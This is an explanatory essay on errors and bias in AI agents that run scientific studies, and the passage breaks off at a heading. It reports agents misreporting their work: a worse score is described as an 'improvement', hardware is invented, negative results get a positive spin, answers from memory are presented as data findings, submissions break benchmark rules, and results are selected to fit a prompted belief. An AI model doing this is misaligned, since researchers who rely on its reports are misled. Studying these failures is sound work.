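# Bias, experimental error and accountability when AI agents do science

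## What does an AI agent do when it runs a study?

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, runs code or instruments, reads the results and chooses its next step in a study by itself. Scientists use such agents to analyse data, run experiments in software and in laboratories, and write up the findings, often with little supervision. The model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software around it that supplies prompts (written instructions), tools and memory, executes the commands the model writes and feeds the output back. A scaffold can also keep a trace, the full record of a run, which includes the model's reasoning text, commands and code, the outputs and the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes a system as an agent if it chooses the next action itself within at least one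 stage of the research, and as a tool if a person makes that choice every time.

Most agents work purely in software. Others direct machines in what is usually called a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine the next choice. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a robot working through a fixed list of samples does not qualify, because nothing it measures changes what it does next.

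### One small study, from question to paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that takes a research topic and some starter code and returns a finished paper. It also examines one of the system's papers in detail, including its flaws, which makes that paper a good example. The system wrote it using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now an old model. The topic was diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into samples resembling their training data. The samples are usually pictures, but in this study they were points on a plane.

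The agent chose what to study, which used to be a researcher's job. In its sixth round of proposing ideas, it suggested splitting the network that removes the noise into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, with a learned weight to balance them. The agent rated this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty, searched a database of papers and marked the idea as new. Lu and colleagues thought the agent's ratings of its own ideas tended to be high. An agent that overrates its ideas can spend a whole study on a question that is dull or already answered.

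People, rather than the agent, chose the data. The starter code came with four small datasets, including the outline of a dinosaur and a pair of crescents known as "moons". An agent that picks its own data can misread what a column measures or choose the dataset that happens to suit its hypothesis.

Next, the agent chose what to compare, against which baseline, and by what measure. It planned to train the old network and the new one on every dataset and compare their KL divergence, a number for how far the generated points lie from the true distribution (lower is better). An analysis path is one complete set of choices about data, variables, exclusions, model and test. Most questions allow several defensible paths, which can lead to different answers.

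Then the scaffold ran the code. When a run crashed, the agent saw the error message and had up to four attempts at a repair. This procedure does not catch code that runs without crashing but does the wrong thing, which happened in this study. The agent wrote a layer to expand each point from two numbers to four for the fine-detail branch, but then passed on only the first two numbers, so nothing was upscaled and no error message appeared.

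After each experiment, the agent took notes in the style of a laboratory journal, a step at which a person would once have interpreted the results. On the dinosaur dataset, KL divergence fell from 0.989 to 0.862, and the paper correctly reports a 12.8% reduction. On the moons dataset, it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which means the new method did slightly worse, but the paper lists this as a "3.3% improvement".

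The agent used the results of each experiment to plan the next, for up to five rounds. Lu and colleagues were impressed that when early results were poor, it reworked the part of the network that sets the weights. The agent also decided when to stop, which a person used to do. Stopping as soon as a result looks good makes it look better than it is.

The agent wrote the paper last. The prompts told it to use only real results, and the main figures match the logs exactly. But the agent also wrote that the study ran on V100 graphics chips. It ran on H100s, and the agent had no way of knowing which chips it was using. Lu and colleagues also suspected that, where the new network worked, it did so for a different reason from the one given in the paper. A second language model, acting as reviewer, recommended rejection but only partly identified the upscaling problem. Overall, Lu and colleagues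 judged that the agent performed like a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it works.

### Some statistics and laboratory terms

Whether a fall from 0.989 to 0.862 means anything depends on how much the score varies by chance. Training a network starts from random numbers, fixed by a "seed", and the same code with a new seed gives a slightly different score. Statisticians use a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the new method had no effect. Many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is false, and a significant effect can still be tiny. A null result is a finding of no significant difference, either because there is no effect or because the study had too little data to detect it.

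P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that came out significant. With no real effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so *k* independent tests have a chance of 1 − 0.95^*k* of producing at least one. That is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. Re-analysing data twenty ways used to take a person days, but an agent can do it in minutes. P-hacking is one form of post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing which results look best. A person or an agent can do this without bad intent.

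Machine learning researchers guard against inflated scores by splitting their data. A model learns from training data, its developers compare versions on validation data, and the test data stay hidden until the end. If information from the test data reaches the method early, which is called data leakage, the final score comes out too high. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) built this split into a benchmark for AI agents. The agent sees its validation scores while it works, but only the hidden test score counts. An audit by Jaffe and Sherburn still found submissions that broke the rules, and a third of those had trained on the validation data.

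Laboratory scientists rely on controls and replicates. A control is the same experiment without the ingredient under test. Replicates are repeats under identical conditions, and the variation in their results shows how large a difference chance alone can make.

### From robot scientists to the agents of 2026

Machines that choose their own experiments are older than language models. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, date the first published system for optimising chemical reactions to 1988. It used a robot arm and a light-absorbance meter, and adjusted quantities and reaction times unaided. The best-known early example is Adam, a "robot scientist" commissioned at the end of 2005. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how it searched for the unidentified genes that encode certain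 yeast enzymes. Adam derived candidate genes from a logical model of yeast metabolism, grew strains lacking each candidate with and without particular nutrients, and compared replicates with ordinary yeast as the control. It tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. Its builders checked three of those by hand and found support for six more in the literature. A sister machine, Eve, screened drug candidates and became a model for later self-driving laboratories, including the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose reports of new materials were later criticised.

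Adam could work on only one kind of question. Systems built on language models don't have that restriction, but they lack Adam's explicit logic. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, wrote papers for less than $15 each. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report submitting three papers by a later version to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, but the other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Each paper took about 15 hours and cost about $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. By October 2026, Ha was running several coding agents in parallel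 from first idea to report, either alongside a researcher or alone (*The Agentic Scientist*, 2026).

Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 20 models and 24 recruited experts. The models and experts only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values the data leave plausible) of 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. This is strong evidence that agents can design experiments and interpret results well.

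It also comes from problems with a fast, clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four of them, the efficiency of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, though four problems are too few for the drop to be significant. The models were worse than the experts particularly at deciding whether a difference was real. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human contestants first measured the spread between repeat runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

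Agents are also weak at choosing research questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from agents with the directions that human research communities took, and the agents fell well short. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 matched the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

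### Why a proof checker has no counterpart in biology

An agent's weak judgment matters less in mathematics, because a proof checker, a program such as Lean, can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker accepts the proof, the statement follows from its premises, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks by how hard they are to satisfy without being right: proof checkers first, then executable tests, then simulators and physical measurements, and finally the model's assessment of its own work.

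Empirical science has nothing at the top of that ranking. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a check costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The serious difficulty is that tests are only partly informative, as one of Adam's experiments shows. The machine predicted that a certain yeast gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, ran growth experiments with 11 nutrients, and got the pattern it expected. Sparkes and colleagues nevertheless count the conclusion as incorrect. The gene codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same pattern, and Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation. The gene may also encode glutaminase.

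Many current agents don't use physical measurements to decide what to do next. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that feed results back into their next step. Physical measurements guided only one of them, a materials platform older than language-model agents, and most of the others used an internal score. The classification is rough, since a second coder working from abstracts agreed on the level of autonomy only half the time.

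### Error, bias and deception

The diffusion paper has more than one kind of flaw. The upscaling slip is an unintended error. The code departed from the plan, and nothing suggests that the departure favoured any particular result. Bias is a tendency for errors to favour one kind of result. Calling a worse score an "improvement" could be a single slip, but Lu and colleagues noticed that the paper tended to put a positive spin on its negative results, which is bias. Telling the two apart usually takes many runs, because a single mistake can't show a tendency.

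An agent deceives when it makes a false statement because the statement will mislead someone. The invented V100s are not nearly enough evidence of that. Papers of this type name their hardware, and the model filled in a plausible chip. A trace can show that a claim has no basis in the run, but it seldom shows why the model made the claim. The subject here is unintended error and bias. Deliberate deception by AI systems is a separate problem that needs different tests, although a reader who relies on a false number is no better off if it was an honest mistake.

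### Degrees of supervision

How many of these flaws people catch depends on which parts of the study they check. King describes six levels of autonomy, from ordinary software to open-ended research without people, and warns that a high level does not indicate quality. Knowing what the supervisor actually does is more useful for judging a result than knowing the level.

| Supervision | What a person does | Example |
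|---|---|---|
| Every step | Approves each action | ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023 |
| Every stage | Picks the ideas, code and drafts that go forward | The AI Scientist's workshop papers |
| Exceptions | Steps in when something goes wrong | Most self-driving laboratories |
| Final paper | Sets the topic, then reads the manuscript | The AI Scientist in 2024 |

Public descriptions often leave unclear how much people were involved. No person edited the AI Scientist's workshop papers, but people chose the most promising outputs at every stage, so its acceptance rate of one in three applies only to hand-picked papers. Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, had three of four papers accepted with "varying levels of human input", according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. Ding and colleagues found that descriptions of 21 of 24 systems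 disclosed human involvement at some point, which can mean anything from approving each step to typing in a topic.

The errors in the diffusion study take different degrees of checking to find. Anyone who reads the final paper can see that results on the moons dataset got worse by comparing two numbers. Discovering that the paper names the wrong chip requires a record of the hardware. Finding the upscaling error requires reading the code, so a supervisor who receives only the manuscript can't find it.

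## Do an agent's conclusions follow the data or its prior beliefs?

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents a file of gene activity in cells from a human hamstring tendon. They asked which of four genes had identified the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The expected answer is PECAM1, a standard marker, but Zhang and Li had deleted it from one version of the file. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 searched that version and reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

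PECAM1 was the best guess, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types. But the agent relied on what the model had learned in training and took almost nothing from the file. A model has prior beliefs like this about any well-studied question.

A single correct answer can't show whether an agent followed the data or its prior beliefs. Zhang and Li imagine two agents that run the same commands on the original file, see the same output and give the same answer. If the data had been different, only one would have changed its answer. Anyone grading this run alone must give both agents the same mark, however closely they read the trace. The only way to tell the agents apart is to change the data and run them again. An agent has evidence grounding if its answer changes when the evidence in the supplied data changes, and stays the same when the evidence does.

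### How a prior belief should give way

Prior beliefs are not a fault in themselves, and probability theory has a rule for combining them with data. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, writes it for a familiar explanation F, an unfamiliar one U and data D:

log [P(U | D) / P(F | D)] = log [P(D | U) / P(D | F)] + log [P(U) / P(F)]

How strongly a scientist should favour an unfamiliar explanation after seeing the data depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how much better it predicts the data than the familiar explanation does. Suppose the familiar explanation starts out 10,000 times more plausible, and the unfamiliar one predicts the data 100 times better. The scientist should still favour the familiar explanation by 100 to one. If the unfamiliar one predicts the data a million times better, the scientist should favour it instead.

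Nobody can read a model's prior beliefs directly, so experimenters alter the data and check whether its conclusions change. Chauhan simulated worlds with slightly wrong physics and gave the observations to an agent based on Claude Code, without naming the phenomenon. In one world, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of Newton's 2. The agent recovered the unfamiliar exponent in four of five runs. In one of those four, it noticed that the orbit slowly rotated, which rules out Newton's law. So an agent can abandon one of the most familiar laws in physics when the evidence is clear.

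The agent did worse with drag, recovering the altered law in one run of five. In one of the failures, its best fit had drag growing with speed to the power 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. The agent seems to have put its prior belief ahead of the data, though a general preference for simple formulas would also explain the choice. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs and completed only two controls with familiar laws, too few to tell which explanation is right.

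### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li's experiment is more complete. They took their questions from BAISBench, a multiple-choice benchmark based on published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity cell by cell. A single statistic could decide 22 of its 193 questions. In four of those, the original data didn't support the official answer, which left 18. For each question they prepared three altered versions of the data:

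- **Intact evidence.** They shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which leaves the right answer unchanged.
- **Withdrawn evidence.** They removed what an analyst would need to decide, for example by deleting PECAM1.
- **Reversed evidence.** They edited the data to support a different option. In the tendon file they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a muscle stem cell marker, so that PAX7 had the endothelial pattern.

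Zhang and Li chose the deciding statistic in advance and recomputed it on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also rewrote all the files in one standard format because, during development, one agent had detected a swap from an old file name left in a header.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs that pass three tests together:

EGA = P[ correct on the original data, **and** (a changed answer **or** a warning when the evidence is withdrawn), **and** the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed ]

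The warning has to be an explicit statement that the data do not support an answer. The agents ran each version from scratch, with no web access.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
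| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and a short background. Their average EGA was 41%. Shuffling and renaming had almost no effect. Answers matched 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on one file, so the changes under the other edits are real responses to the evidence.

When Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents still scored 77%. The agents said in only 35% of those runs that the data could not decide the question, and in most of that 35% they gave the official answer anyway. Reversing the evidence is a harder test because the file then supports another option. The agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

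Haiku, the smallest Claude model, has the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA. Six agents, including the biomedical agent Biomni (EGA 39%), are too few to show that more knowledgeable models rely less on the data. Part of Haiku's lead also came from cases where it changed its answer after data were withdrawn but didn't say that anything was missing. If only an explicit warning counts as passing the withdrawal test, every agent's EGA falls to between 17% and 28%.

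These percentages are rough because they come from 18 questions. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. All 18 questions have published answers, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would treat a question that nobody has answered before.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent that fails to follow the evidence could simply be bad at analysis. To check this, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the questions and the data with a meaningless code. The measurements and the statistic that decides the answer stayed the same.

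Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, but the share of runs in which they followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The GPT agents' results changed in the same direction.

The best evidence that prior beliefs interfered is that the same agents could do the same analysis, and usually acted on it once codes replaced the names that suggested an answer. Codes also remove other hints about meaning, so the experiment can't prove that prior belief was the only cause. On the full set of questions, agents that had answered correctly without data followed reversals slightly more often than agents that had not (62% against 57%), which points the other way.

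Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems, where the agents had little prior knowledge to recall. When they transformed the data, the agents' answers changed to match in 53% of runs, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). Imprecise analysis limited how often the answers matched. When Zhang and Li scrambled the genotypes, the agents reported an effect near zero without noticing that the signal was gone. A reader could easily take such a null result as proof of no effect.

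### Is it good science to trust what you already know?

A biologist whose file showed PAX7 marking blood vessels would suspect a labelling error before doubting the established biology. In this experiment, the biologist would be right to distrust the file, because Zhang and Li had deliberately altered it. One question concerned the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells. Zhang and Li had moved its activity into cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found that the gene was most active in cones, decided that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods, adding that it had relied on known biology and not on the data. I think this answer was defensible and honestly explained.

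The wording of some questions also supports this defence. The tendon question, for example, is which marker "was used" to identify the cells. That is partly about what the original researchers did, so knowledge of the field is a fair way to answer it.

But if reasonable suspicion explained the results, agents should say when the data look wrong, yet most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents should also readily accept reversals that look ordinary, such as those that only shifted the proportions of cell types, but they followed those 67% of the time, barely more than the overall 61%.

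Much of the apparent stubbornness in cases like PECAM1 arose because the agents had to choose an answer and had no way to express doubt. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence, and never when the data were intact. Credit for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The option had much less effect in runs with reversed evidence, where credit for the original answer fell from 30% to 21%.

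Prior knowledge is harmful when the agent doesn't disclose relying on it. A scientist who analyses a new dataset hopes to learn something independent of the existing literature. If the agent answers from the literature but reports its answer as a finding from the data, readers will count the same evidence twice. Asking the agent how well the data support its answer helps somewhat. Only 13% of runs that kept the old answer after a reversal claimed full support from the data, compared with 84% of runs that followed the reversal.

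In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to draw 21 conclusions from raw single-cell data. The best of 17 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs. In several melanoma tasks, agents selected T cells (immune cells) using the textbook markers of a prolonged response to a tumour, although the tasks called for evidence of which T cells were physically attached to tumour cells and which had multiplied. In another task, Diks and colleagues swapped two labels without changing the measurements, and many models reversed the result to match established biology.

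Shaked and Nagisetty (2026), in *OmicsBench*, tested agents on 97 biology tasks with unaltered data and grouped the agents' failures by cause. Reliance on prior knowledge instead of the data accounted for only 3% to 15% of the grouped failures for every agent except Grok 4.3, for which answers written from memory made up half. Agents much more often returned more results than the task asked for, or applied a selection rule of their own. Some of these rules also rested on prior beliefs, as when an agent tested only a list of candidate genes that it had written itself. An analysis of failures can't detect remembered answers that happen to be right. Roughly a fifth of the correct runs in Zhang and Li's experiment fitted that description, because the agent kept its answer both when the evidence was withdrawn and when it was reversed.

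### Results that agents collect and then ignore

In these experiments, researchers planted or removed the evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what agents do with evidence they gather themselves, using more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, had a known procedure. Others required agents to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in an unknown solution or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

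The agents scored nearly perfectly on the guided procedural tasks, but even the best scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues also tested each model's knowledge and reasoning separately, then fitted a statistical model to see what predicted success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They tried only two simple scaffolds, so a more elaborate one might still help.

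To study the reasoning itself, the researchers turned traces into diagrams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments. In a second pass, it drew links between the steps, such as "this evidence contradicts that hypothesis". A program then searched the diagrams for predefined patterns. It counted evidence as ignored if no link led from that evidence to a later step.

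Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made claims they never tested in 53%. In 26%, they revised a belief after seeing evidence against it. One agent trying to identify a molecule simulated the spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester. The simulation predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, blaming the mismatch on errors in the simulation.

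Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the 619 labelled traces. Such percentages are easy to misread, because an agent that collects more evidence has more chances to leave some unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces and also revised its beliefs most often, in 41%. Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks, where much of the output needs no interpretation.

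Many of the other 74% of traces may have contained no refutation, so the 26% figure does not mean that agents clung to a refuted belief in all of them. The pattern that does indicate stubbornness, a contradiction that the agent never resolves, appeared in 23% of traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% from GPT-4o and 8% from GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are still high for a scientist, but they are far below 74%.

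The labels may also be unreliable. The labelling model was instructed to leave out uncertain links, and every missing link makes it look as if the agent ignored more evidence. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they were reviewing the model's proposed labels, which is easier than labelling from scratch. The appendix also gives conflicting rates of belief revision for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% in its table and 4% in the text introducing the analysis. I trust the exact rates less than the individual traces or the general finding that agents often fail to use their results.

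All three models are now old, and the newer evidence is indirect. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026) describes an agent that planned its own research and spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. The paper proposes a protocol that makes the agent write down each belief and revise it against the evidence. With the protocol, the agent went through the full cycle from hypothesis to updated belief, but hypotheses that started with high confidence tended to keep it. The results don't show whether that confidence was justified or the agent had not tested the hypotheses hard enough. *EvoSCM* (2026) takes a similar approach, storing an agent's beliefs as competing cause-and-effect models that experiments can revise.

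Ríos-García and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so there is no human rate to compare with. People also rarely ask what would prove them wrong unless they have trained themselves to, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which cites 1960 work by the psychologist Peter Wason.

### Right-looking results with the wrong explanation

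An agent can also use its data and get a result that holds up, but explain it incorrectly. Eulig (2026) calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" in *Position*, a paper accepted at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. Eulig gave agents a simulated particle detector buried in ice and asked them to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. There were 28 runs, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models.

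One measure that distinguishes muons from electrons is the share of an event's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line, and a short stretch of its track sends a sharp burst of light to the detector. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over roughly ten nanoseconds. At ten metres, the share is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

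Five Claude runs got only the research question and the simulator. None found this measure, but three came close by calculating the share of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range. At ten metres this share separated the particles very well, at 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and all three agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst, when in fact muons do. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretch the time range and push nearly all the others into its first quarter. The agents had measured the number of photons without realising it. At 25 metres, where the counts are similar, the difference disappeared.

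A wrong explanation matters because scientists use explanations to predict what happens elsewhere. Anyone who relied on these agents' explanation would have expected the method to keep working at a distance where it fails.

Eulig found this pattern in four of the 20 Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs. In another five Claude runs, the prompt included the false belief that electrons have the larger early share. All five agents rejected it after looking at the data. But one then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and defended it by claiming that the muon's track alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. The agent's own table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds. It had checked the belief in the prompt more carefully than its own explanation.

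When Eulig supplied the right measure, all five Claude agents applied it correctly and noted that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where there were too few photons. They carried out analysis well and found its limits when the task asked them to.

Eulig suggests a test that takes little effort, which is to work out what the agent's explanation predicts in a setting the agent did not use to support it, then check whether the prediction holds. This exposed four of the seven cases, and recomputing the known good measure exposed the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so this result doesn't show how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass.

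One person did all the classifying, and some cases were borderline. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website counts four Gemini cases. The full paper counts three, because in a fourth run the result did not hold up when Eulig recomputed it. The study shows that the problem exists in two model families, but not how common it is.

A test on fresh data may not catch a wrong explanation, as Chauhan's experiments with altered physics show. Only one of the five drag runs found the true law, but all five predicted unseen motion well enough to pass, including the one that reported linear drag even though its own fit contradicted that. The true law and the wrong one gave similar predictions over the speeds in the test. Four of the five gravity runs found the right law, but only one of the five passed the prediction test, probably because small errors in the fitted numbers build up over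 many orbits.

### When things that occur together look like cause and effect

In the detector example, an agent could have exposed its mistake by moving to another distance. In other cases, no analysis of the available data can confirm an explanation, and the right conclusion is that the cause is unknown. Diks and colleagues included such a task. Agents had to compare melanoma cells physically attached to T cells with melanoma cells on their own, then say which gene programmes were more active in the attached cells and what that meant.

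Two programmes stood out. One is a response to low oxygen, which was consistent across patients and appeared to belong to the tumour cells. The other is an immune response whose origin is unclear. Tumour cells with that programme may attract T cells, contact with a T cell may switch the programme on, or some of the measured RNA may have come from the attached T cell. The researchers collected the cells after they had paired up, so the data fit all three explanations.

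None of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold passed. The agents often managed the technically demanding part, identifying plausible tumour states and immune signals, but then presented the association between them as a mechanism with a direction. Prior knowledge probably made this easier, since known immunology can readily explain either direction. The grading accepted only answers from a fixed vocabulary, which Diks and colleagues acknowledge can penalise valid conclusions, but that vocabulary included labels for expressing the caution this task required.

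To determine the direction of causation, someone would have to measure the tumour cells before the T cells reach them, or put the two together in a dish and watch what changes. The agent could not determine it by analysing the same file better.

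## Can agents draw opposite conclusions from the same data?

An agent can follow its data faithfully and still reach different answers depending on how it analyzes them. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among many defensible analyses that may give different results. For example, an analyst could study whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state using an international survey that has asked people in dozens of countries whether their government should provide jobs, health care, housing and so on. The analyst must decide which answers to use, which countries and years to include, and whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or by recent net arrivals (the flow). Competent people would defend different choices.

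Human analysts disagree under these conditions too. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues published results from 73 research teams that had tested this question on the same data. The estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the analytic features the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance and left 95.2% unexplained. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project that asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

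### Why twenty tries are not one test

When there is no effect, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of giving at least one false positive. An analyst who runs all twenty and reports only the best publishes a p-value calculated as if there had been a single test. Picking the best of many test-set scores in machine learning inflates results in the same way.

Analyses of one dataset are rarely independent, because they reuse the same people and often the same variables. When two analyses tend to produce false alarms together, the second adds little risk. If twenty tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% when the tests are independent and 5% when they always give the same answer. Positively correlated tests usually fall somewhere in between, so the number of tests an agent ran isn't enough to determine its error rate.

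An analyst who runs only one test can still produce too many false positives if they chose the test after looking at the data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a simple example in which an agent reports a certain analysis with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports something else. The agent is therefore more likely to report the analysis when *p* is small. If there is no effect, the analysis is significant 9.75% of the time when it is reported, nearly twice the nominal 5%.

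### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou at Stanford tested whether a belief stated in the prompt would steer an agent's choices. They used four questions on which researchers have disagreed: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. The datasets were real and ranged from 5,912 participants for gut bacteria to about 152,000 for immigration.

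For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two opposing beliefs and assigned each to 20 agents, for a total of 160 agents. On immigration, for example, half the agents were told to act as scientists who wanted tougher laws and thought that immigration undermines support for welfare. The other half were told to act as scientists who wanted looser laws and thought that immigration might increase support. Every prompt ended with the same request for a rigorous analysis, and none asked for a particular result.

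The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds and could see its earlier results as it went. It then picked one of the 100 models as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

On all four questions, the two sides reported different results. The immigration agents tended to find what their prompt said they believed. The two sides' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' gap was 72% as large as the gap among 42 human teams with a stated view, which was 0.028.

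Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which breaks any link with opinion. The agents on the two sides still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.008.

Bad statistics can't explain most of this. A different model, GPT-5.4, checked a summary of each reported analysis for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), with similar rates for both sides. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged 40 of the analyses. Three people judged each one, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. They often disagreed, so a pass means only that the analysis was defensible. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the human reviewers saw the 99 statistical models that the agent had left out.

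The prompts put more pressure on the agents than the phrase "stated belief" suggests, because they told the agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were most credible and important, and reminded them of their perspective at the start of every round. The task required each agent to try 100 models, so the experiment shows how a belief affects a long search, but not how often an agent would start one without being told to.

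### Searching for a result and choosing one

Human teams usually submit only their final analysis, but Miao and colleagues had a log of every model the agents tried. This let them separate two ways a belief can affect the result. An agent can try more of the analyses that tend to support its belief (exploration), and it can pick a result that fits its belief from those it has already tried (post-hoc selection).

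In the first round, agents assigned opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged over later rounds as they tried different approaches. The gap widened again when they chose what to report, because the chosen model fitted the assigned belief better than the average model from round ten. Both the exploration and the choice of what to report contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

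Two of the immigration agents ran almost the same simple regression and got a small negative association. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with the pro-immigration prompt wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the result, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. This adjustment is reasonable, but asking for it only when the result is unwelcome is biased. Models with the adjustment were also somewhat less likely to give a positive answer.

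The measure of immigration mattered far more. Models that used the stock mostly gave negative results, and models that used the flow tended to give positive ones. The odds that an agent used the flow were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration prompt as with the anti-immigration one. Long-settled residents and recent arrivals might affect opinion differently, so some of these opposite conclusions are answers to different questions. But a gap remained when Miao and colleagues made every agent estimate the effect of the stock on one combined welfare score.

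Exploration is the harder of the two to detect afterwards. A reader with the agent's log can check whether the reported model is typical of the 100. But if the agent spent ten rounds drifting towards its belief, the models in the log will have drifted too, and a biased result can look typical.

### Newer models ignore the belief

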